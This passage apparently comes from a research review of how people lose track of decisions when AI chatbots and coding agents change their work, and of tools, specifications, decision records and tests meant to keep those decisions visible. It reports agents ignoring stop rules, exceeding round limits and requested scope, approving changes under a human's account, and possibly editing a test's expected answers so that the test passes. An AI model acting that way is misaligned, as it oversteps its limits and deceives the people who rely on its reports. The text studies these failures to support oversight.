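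Someone who relies on such a system could come across an AI system's interpretation months later and mistake it for something they read in a book. Ouilhet Olmos also describes an influence that citations wouldn't reveal. Alicia wrote in one of its weekly notes that it was serving his "stated concerns" but missing where he was really heading. He then put aside a writing project he had kept mentioning and followed the other work. He says he can't tell whether the note sharpened his judgement or replaced part of it.

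### Agreed changes that disappeared from a design

*DuoSketch* (Shi, Quek and colleagues, 2026) has a more complete record of what people decided. The researchers recorded 12 pairs of people in Singapore designing a portable product for commuters. Each pair shared a drawing canvas, but each person had a separate chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers could compare what a pair had agreed with what the chatbots produced next, without relying on anyone's memory.

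For two of the 12 pairs, a later AI response left out a change the pair had agreed on. Both cases happened in the last of the four design phases, when the pairs were preparing their final concepts.

One pair was designing a collapsible water bottle. Earlier, one of them had asked her chatbot for solar-powered filtration. In the last phase, they agreed to remove the solar panel to save weight and to charge the bottle instead, and they drew a new sketch with a charging port and no panel. When she asked the chatbot to help refine this sketch, its image included solar panels again. Her old request was still in the chat history. After she told the chatbot that they had decided to remove the panels, the next image left them out.

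The other pair had combined a folding chair with an app that counts down to the next train by putting a small screen on the chair's pouch. They had developed the combination with one person's chatbot. When the other person asked their own chatbot to illustrate the countdown, it drew a phone and a platform display. That chatbot's history was about the original app, and the request included neither an image nor a transcript of the discussion. The partner noticed that the transcript was missing, and once the pair attached it to later requests, the chatbot described a portable product with a built-in screen.

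The bottle is the better example of an AI system undoing a decision, because the second chatbot never received the full decision. Both pairs noticed the problem quickly, probably because a solar panel is easy to see and two people were looking. A changed definition in a script is harder to see, and there is no second person looking for it.

Two pairs out of 12 is 17%, but with so few pairs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The figure also doesn't measure how often the chatbots undid a decision when they had the chance, since some pairs may not have reversed an earlier choice.

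A related problem was more common. In eight of the 12 pairs, a response left out something the pair had already worked out. One pair planned a hub at every other bus stop, so that each would also serve the stops on either side. They gave a chatbot their diagram without explaining this rule, and it proposed hubs at all 143 of Singapore's MRT train stations.

### What developers report about their own reviewing

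Wu and colleagues surveyed far more people than these cases cover, but in much less detail. They recruited developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, submissions that failed attention checks or were completed suspiciously fast, and a few that appeared to come from AI systems. Nearly two thirds of the respondents who gave a country lived in the United States, and half of the sample used agents every day.

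| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction | 65% |
| They step in because the agent has changed more than they requested | 51% |
| They inspect diffs when they review the agent's code | 56% |
| They find it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code | 51% |
| They agree that line-by-line review can't keep up with the agent's code | 69% |
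| They sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long | 50% |
| They log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

The 50% who approve code they don't fully understand to save time are the clearest evidence here that people knowingly accept a gap in their understanding. The true share who approve such code could be higher, because the statement gives saving time as the reason, and someone who approves it because it passes its tests could truthfully disagree. The figure could also overstate the problem, since a developer who did this once with a minor function could agree.

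The finding that 51% step in over unrequested changes is harder to interpret. It shows that such changes are a familiar problem, but only among people who notice at least some of them.

In the survey, 61% of developers who reviewed code carefully often approved some of an agent's actions without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The survey was too small to tell whether that difference is real. People who inspected diffs were more careful about approving some sensitive actions, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. And 34% gave agents a high degree of independence in planning, where many design decisions are made.

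*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) is more reassuring. It combines 13 observations of experienced developers at work with a survey of 99, and concludes that they plan before implementing and validate everything an agent produces. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a developer can plan a feature carefully, confirm that it works and still approve a function she couldn't explain. The later survey also included less experienced people, and agents had become much more capable by then.

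### Studies that follow people over time

A survey taken once can't show whether people's understanding fades. Oertel and colleagues note that studies of people's poor understanding of particular software are still rare. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) is one that covers several weeks. It analyses 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, an average of three each. The diaries did not count towards the students' grades. Over eight weeks, teams of four to six built an app with features such as mood tracking and a step counter. Most of the students who used AI used ChatGPT or Gemini.

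Ahmad found that some students added AI-written code without understanding it, then struggled when a later stage of the project required them to change it. One wrote that they then had "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax of language". Others accepted code that didn't take the rest of their project into account, put less effort into working things out alone, or missed errors because they knew too little to check the answer. This last problem is hard to fix by telling people to be careful, because the people who most need to check the code lack the knowledge to do it.

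Some students avoided the problem. One rewrote AI-generated code and made sure to understand it before using it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) draws on Ahmad's study to argue that how much people use AI is a poor guide to how much they understand. A person can delegate a lot and still test and explain the result, while one important component that nobody understands can cause serious trouble.

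The students wrote their diaries during the project, so the diaries rely less on hindsight than Storey's diagnosis does. But Ahmad doesn't say how many students showed each pattern, and the study had no group working without AI. A student who struggles with basic syntax may never have learned it, which is different from losing track of a design. The diaries make it plausible that gaps in understanding cause trouble weeks later, but they don't show how often this happens or how much AI adds to the usual difficulties of beginners.

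For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Ninety-five engineers completed both surveys. Eighty-two percent of participants said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly towards checking it. They consistently felt more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, particularly in concentration and mental effort.

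These results fit the idea that people now supervise more and write less. However, the engineers rated their own time and experience, and nobody tested whether they understood their projects. The second survey was open only to people who still used AI assistants, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped using them after losing control of a project. The surveys also mostly predate the coding agents that now make many changes at once.

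### Whether anyone needs full understanding

All of this matters less if people can work well without understanding everything. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, the programmer Vivek Haldar argues that they always have. Managers depend on work they couldn't do, and programmers use libraries they have never read. Haldar's own main example is the compiler, which produces machine instructions that hardly anyone inspects. Nobody could write an app while keeping the operating system and the processor's electronics in mind. In his view, a good abstraction lets people forget what lies beneath it and think about larger things.

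Haldar also objects to the word "debt" because it makes accepting code you don't fully understand sound like a mistake. People borrow for good reasons, such as buying a house or growing a company. A start-up that needs to find customers quickly may sensibly accept code it doesn't fully understand, just as it accepts messy code. He compares this to financial leverage, which can multiply both gains and losses.

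One reply is that managers and library users can ask someone who understands the code. If a manager doesn't know why a system stores data in a certain way, an engineer can tell her. If a library behaves oddly, its maintainers can usually explain why. When an agent writes code that nobody reads, there may be no such person. Haldar himself says the fear behind cognitive debt is that no human ever held the theory of the program.

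Asking the agent what code does often works, and some of Ahmad's students used AI for this. Asking why the code is that way is less reliable. Once the original conversation is gone, an agent has to guess the reasons from the code, and it may give a convincing reason for a choice that nobody considered.

The reply has a weakness too, because most people never ask anyone about their compiler. They trust it because a published standard specifies what it should do and thousands of other users would notice if it went wrong. A script that an agent wrote for one researcher has no other users, and no standard unless she writes one. This difference probably matters more than whether there is someone to ask.

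Haldar accepts much of this. He says that agents aren't compilers yet, that people still have to supervise most of the agents' work, and that people are bad at supervising systems that rarely fail. He thinks a written specification can already replace reading the code for some kinds of app, though he doesn't say which. His rule is to understand "the right layer" for the decision at hand. Under that rule, the dropout researcher could ignore most of her code, but she would first have to know which lines contain decisions.

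The comparison with borrowing has a similar problem. A company with a loan knows how much it owes and when it has to pay, but according to Ahmad, a team can't see a gap in its understanding until a task requires more than the team knows. Storey's students reached that point in the middle of a semester, when they tried to make a simple change.

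## Trials of tools and records that keep decisions visible

Writers in the Röttger experiments did not edit more when they were warned in general terms that AI can distort meaning. Other remedies flag the specific change, or preserve the original decision so that someone can compare the work with it later. These remedies address different failures, and they range from ones tested in controlled studies to proposals that nobody has validated.

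### Interfaces that make choices noticeable

Glassman and colleagues point out that design guidelines often recommend making an AI system's choices easy to undo, but people can't undo a choice they haven't noticed. They call an interface "AI-resilient" if it helps people notice the system's choices and gives them enough context to judge those choices without much extra work. Context matters because there is often no single best choice. For example, only the researcher can decide whether someone who uses the app without logging in counts as having dropped out of her study.

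According to Glassman and colleagues, people can miss a choice for several reasons:

- The interface hides it, as when a spam filter removes a message from the inbox.
- It is visible but outside the person's focus, like one changed line in a long diff.
- The person sees that something changed but would have to remember the earlier version to know what.
- It doesn't look like a choice, because the system presents it as a fact or always chooses the same thing.
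- The person doesn't bother to think about it, as with new terms and conditions.

The calendar-month rule probably didn't look like a choice, because grouping by month seems natural in a monthly table. A diff would show the researcher the line, but she would be more likely to notice the rule if she saw two versions of the table, one for each definition. Glassman and colleagues make a similar suggestion, based on a theory of learning that people may not notice a feature until they see it vary.

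The only interface they consider fully AI-resilient is a reading tool that some of them helped to build. A language model identifies words that could be cut from a sentence without losing its core meaning, and the tool prints them in lighter grey so that readers can skim the dark words but still read the rest. Earlier versions let readers hide the grey words, which kept them from noticing when a hidden word was important. In user studies, people answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately with this tool than with ordinary text.

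This is good evidence for one alternative to AI summaries when there is an original text to keep on the page. There is no such text when an agent writes a new script. Glassman and colleagues also concede that these interfaces may require more effort. They doubt that a second AI system could notice choices on people's behalf, because it would make choices of its own. The AI reviewer in Sagenschneider's experiment did so.

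### Maps of structural change

Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested *Rasoi*, a tool that mainly addresses people's failure to notice changes and may also help them explain their programs. After an agent edits a program, Rasoi maps the program's architecture and highlights the parts and connections that the agent added, modified or removed. The developer can start with an overview of the system and the outside services it uses, then zoom in on smaller parts.

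Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. The researchers asked them about it every day and interviewed them at the end. Several had noticed problems with its help:

- One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The map's legend showed that something had gone, and the developer realised that the agent had removed a sound that warned users.
- Another had asked for a website's code to be split into modules, but the map showed no new parts. When the developer ran the code, it was broken.
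- A developer who was extending a machine learning project found that the agent had not updated the scripts for loading and evaluation, which explained why the results had barely improved.

The study had no control group, and Sahni and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate Rasoi's value from that of an ordinary diff or a summary by the agent. A diff would also have shown the missing sound, for example, as deleted lines. Ten of the 12 participants agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, and only two agreed that it made them trust the agent more. But nobody tested their understanding, and Zindulka and colleagues found that people can be confident and wrong about their own work.

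The map also depends on how well the coding agent describes the program's architecture. Developers give the agent rules for this description, and Rasoi draws whatever the agent describes. If the agent overlooks a connection, the map will lack it.

In the dropout project, Rasoi might well show that the new table script has no connection to the file with the shared definition. It would be less useful for the switch from logins to activity, because that doesn't change the structure and the map would at best mark one part as modified. Rasoi is designed to leave out minor detail so that the map stays readable, and one participant, a physicist, found it "a bit too macro scale" for tracing how a change would affect later calculations.

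Participants mostly opened the map after a large change or a failed bug fix. Eight of the 12 agreed that it was most useful at specific moments. A tool like this may therefore work better for occasional checks than for constant monitoring.

### Labels for who wrote what

A provenance display shows where each part of a document came from, so it can help when a writer's source memory fails. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) presents a writing tool that shows provenance cues while the writer is deciding whether to accept a suggestion, but the finished document doesn't show which parts came from AI. The paper proposes lasting records, including faint highlighting of AI passages, a revision history that separates the writer's edits from accepted suggestions, and a running percentage of AI text.

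Programmers seem to want something similar. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers, who said they wanted AI tools to show provenance and to have explicit limits on their authority. What they said they wanted may differ from what they would keep using.

Highlighting would miss an important kind of mistake because it tracks words, not ideas. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people were worst at remembering an idea's source when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words. Highlighting would label those sentences as the person's. A percentage would also hardly change if an agent replaced "login" with "activity". The CoTrace viewer avoids this problem by tracing requirements.

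### Specifications before code

In specification-first development, a person and an agent agree on a written description of what a program should do before the agent writes any code. This could make implicit decisions explicit while they are still easy to change. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, argue that the specification should serve as a contract between people and agents, and that teams should derive the code, tests and documentation from it. They rely mainly on practitioners' reports and vision papers, and present their model as a first step that still needs testing.

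Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active repositories for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. Eight of the practitioners had built tools for spec-driven development. Some practitioners found that drafting a specification with an agent helped them work out what they wanted, including one who reads the agent's draft asking, "is that what I want?"

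But agents wrote most of the drafts, and most of the practitioners who only used the tools read only parts of them or had other agents review them. A person may then miss a decision that an agent made implicitly in the specification. The man who wanted double-blind reviewing for his conference website had this problem with a long plan.

The repositories also show little sign of shared review. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines. Most files (81.5%) had only one recorded commit, meaning nobody had saved a later revision. A single commit doesn't always indicate neglect, because some tools create a new file for every change and archive the old ones.

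Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this benefit from improvements in the models.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a stricter version of the method, which they had designed for Claude Code. The user must approve a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, each before the next stage begins. The agent that carries out a task may change only the files listed for it. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with a list it made at the start of the round. If it finds a change that was not declared in any task, it is supposed to stop.

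The researchers used the workflow themselves for nine pieces of work in seven projects. The main agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those 11 cases. It recorded some other undeclared changes as clean. Most of the flagged changes came from requests the researchers had made partway through or from the software environment, so they weren't necessarily harmful. Still, the agent often failed to follow the stopping rule, which existed only as an instruction. Abdo and Brom describe another study, by Dhruv and colleagues, in which one AI process ran for 67 rounds although its prompt set a limit of 30. When software enforced the limits, such processes kept to them.

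A check on files also can't protect a definition inside a file the agent is allowed to edit. The request to include phone users gave the agent a good reason to change the main analysis, so the check would have allowed the switch from logins to activity.

Stating limits in the request may help too. Abdo and Brom report a test by Qu and colleagues that ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 pairs of scenarios. Claude Code went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't spell out what was allowed, and in none when it did. But the researcher can list only the limits she thinks of beforehand.

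### Decision records

A decision record mainly helps people who have forgotten who made a choice or can no longer explain it. *One Size Fits All?* (2026) reproduces a short example in a format that Michael Nygard popularised, with headings for the status, context, decision and consequences. The example records that a team chose to get food data from an outside service to avoid building and maintaining its own system.

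Abdo and Brom's format adds the rejected alternatives and an observable event that should prompt a review. Recording such an event could have helped when Claude Code extended Hall's study of postal voting. The definition in the code stayed the same, but California began mailing ballots to everyone. If the original record had listed that change as a reason to review the definition, an agent or a person might have known to reconsider it.

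*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) reports that about half of the repositories that use decision records contain only one to five. AI could reduce the work of writing them. *GADR* (2026) describes a system that generated records from transcripts of student groups' meetings. Fifteen participants gave 55 ratings of individual decisions, and in 51 of these they said the system's suggestions helped them remember what they had decided. These ratings reflect the participants' impressions and did not test their memory. One participant noted that the group had discussed a Python script but had not definitely decided to use it. If a record lists an idea like that as a decision and nobody corrects it, the team could later believe it had made that decision.

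van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, led a 90-minute discussion with 22 practitioners and researchers at a software conference in July 2026. Participants described documenting decisions as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. They also said that agents now need the records as much as people do, because an agent forgets the project between sessions. One participant's organisation has a document of architectural rules that only people may edit, so that it stays short and precise.

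Van Heesch and colleagues warn about "fly-by approval", in which people who are often asked to confirm things approve them out of habit, as they do with cookie banners. This is their interpretation of the discussion, and they did not measure it. If people approve AI-written records in the same way, the records won't show what anyone decided. The group was also small and fairly academic. Of the 18 participants who returned a questionnaire, 12 worked in academia, and five rated their expertise in architecture as proficient or expert.

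Even a log of approvals can be misleading. Abdo and Brom mention a twelve-week study of 263 code changes at a financial technology start-up. Each change needed approval from someone other than its author, but for 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

### Standing instructions and their accuracy

Instruction files tell an agent how to work, rather than explaining choices as decision records do. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md. The researcher could use such a file to tell the agent to use the shared definition of dropout in every script. The instruction is meant to prevent unwanted changes, but it won't help her notice any that still happen.

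Agents may follow these files even when the files are out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested this on 40 projects whose instructions no longer matched the code. For example, a file might specify one way of printing progress messages after the team had moved to another. Claude Code typically pointed out the conflict in its final reply but followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents to trust the code over the documentation, the agents followed the code about nine times out of ten and never rewrote existing code.

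That sentence could cause trouble in the dropout project. After the request about phone users, the file would still contain the researcher's definition, while the code would contain the agent's. An agent that relied on the code would spread the new definition further. She could ask it to stop whenever the file and the code disagree, but it would then interrupt her more often.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* measured how often instruction files are wrong by comparing 3,602 of them, from 3,346 open-source projects, with the projects' code. The researchers checked 41,090 statements that name a file or folder and 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others.

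The paths named in the files were mostly correct. An automated check couldn't find 5.3% of them, but a researcher examined a sample of the missing paths by hand and found that only 42% were real errors. The rest included examples and folders that appear only when the software is built or run. The estimated error rate is about 2.2% (5.3% × 0.42), compared with 3.5% for the introductory README files that projects write for people.

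The rules were less reliable. At least 33 of the 184, or 18%, were broken on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of these stayed broken. The true figure is probably higher, because the program missed a violation in five of the 40 apparently intact rules that the researchers checked. If the same proportion holds for all 129 rules that seemed intact throughout, about 16 more were broken.

A written record can drift from the code or be wrong from the start. Of the locations that were correct when written, 2.6% became outdated, over a median of less than two months. Developers or agents fixed 61% of these, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been outdated for a median of 59 days. Only four rules held at first and failed later, compared with 33 confirmed cases of rules broken from the start. In 26 of those 33 cases, all of the offending code was older than the project's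 first instruction file. Many of these teams seem to have written down the architecture they wanted rather than the one they had. A few made this clear, for example by noting that they were still removing a forbidden library, but most did not.

The researchers also looked for later violations of the rules and confirmed them in 5 of 1,728 commits with signs of agent involvement and 9 of 5,752 others. These are too few to tell whether agents break rules more often. The study covers only locations and dependencies. Checking whether a file correctly describes the meaning of "dropout" would require a different kind of test.

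### Three checks on the dropout definition

Suppose the researcher sets up three inexpensive checks before she asks the agent for anything else. The times below are invented for illustration.

She spends five minutes writing a dated note at the top of the file with the definition:

> Dropout means 30 days without a login. I chose this on 12 January because most people who return do so within four weeks. The definition will need review if the app stops requiring logins.

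The note records whose decision it was and why, so it helps with source memory and explaining the result. It won't alert her to a change unless she or someone else rereads it.

She then spends 20 minutes on a test that applies the shared definition to invented users and compares the results with answers she worked out by hand. Ana goes 29 days between logins, so she isn't a dropout. Ben logs in on 2 March and does nothing more until he logs in on 20 April, so he is a dropout. Chloe logs in on 1 March, then uses the phone version every day until the end of April without logging in, so she is a dropout too.

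When the agent switches from logins to activity, Chloe no longer counts as a dropout and the test fails. Without her, the test would pass, because Ana and Ben get the same result under both definitions. The test would still miss a change from 30 days to 40, because all three results would stay the same. Adding a fourth user with 31 days between logins would make the test catch that change.

Finally, after every fourth revision, she spends ten minutes checking the scripts, tables and text against three requirements from the first version: the period is 30 days, the event is a login, and the same rule applies everywhere. This is quicker than reading a full diff against that version.

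| Change | Dated note | Test | Comparison with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main analysis switches from logins to activity | Helps only if someone rereads it | Catches it immediately | Catches it after at most three more revisions |
| The table script counts by calendar month | Helps only if someone rereads it | Misses it, because the script doesn't use the shared definition | Catches it if she checks every script |
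| The methods section describes people who "stopped using the app before the study ended" | Helps only if someone rereads it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The app stops requiring logins, but the code stays the same | Gives a reason to review the definition, if someone remembers it | Misses it | Misses it, because the definition still matches |

The agent could make the test pass by changing the expected answers along with the definition. The researcher can guard against this by keeping the answers in a file the agent can't edit. She would then have to update them herself before a new definition could pass. This makes it harder to accept a change without thinking, though she could still do so if she were rushing to meet a deadline.

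The checks take 55 minutes over twelve revisions: five for the note, 20 for the test and 30 for three comparisons. If redoing the tables and text after a reviewer found the problem would take her eight hours, the checks save time on average when they reduce the chance of this by more than about 11 percentage points (55 ÷ 480). They may not be worth the time for a weekend project. The test can also give false alarms. If she decides activity is the better measure, the test will fail, and she might spend another five minutes updating the answers and the note.

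More frequent comparisons would find problems earlier but take longer. Suppose a change is equally likely in any revision and she always recognises it. If she compares every four revisions, an average of 1.5 more revisions will build on the change before she finds it. If she compares every two, the average falls to 0.5, but the comparisons take an hour in total.

All three checks protect only decisions she has already identified. If the agent left out everyone who used the app for less than a day, the dropout rate could change a lot even though the definition stayed the same. The note, the test and her three requirements don't cover who belongs in the study, so she would have to find that choice by reading the code or asking the agent what else it had decided.
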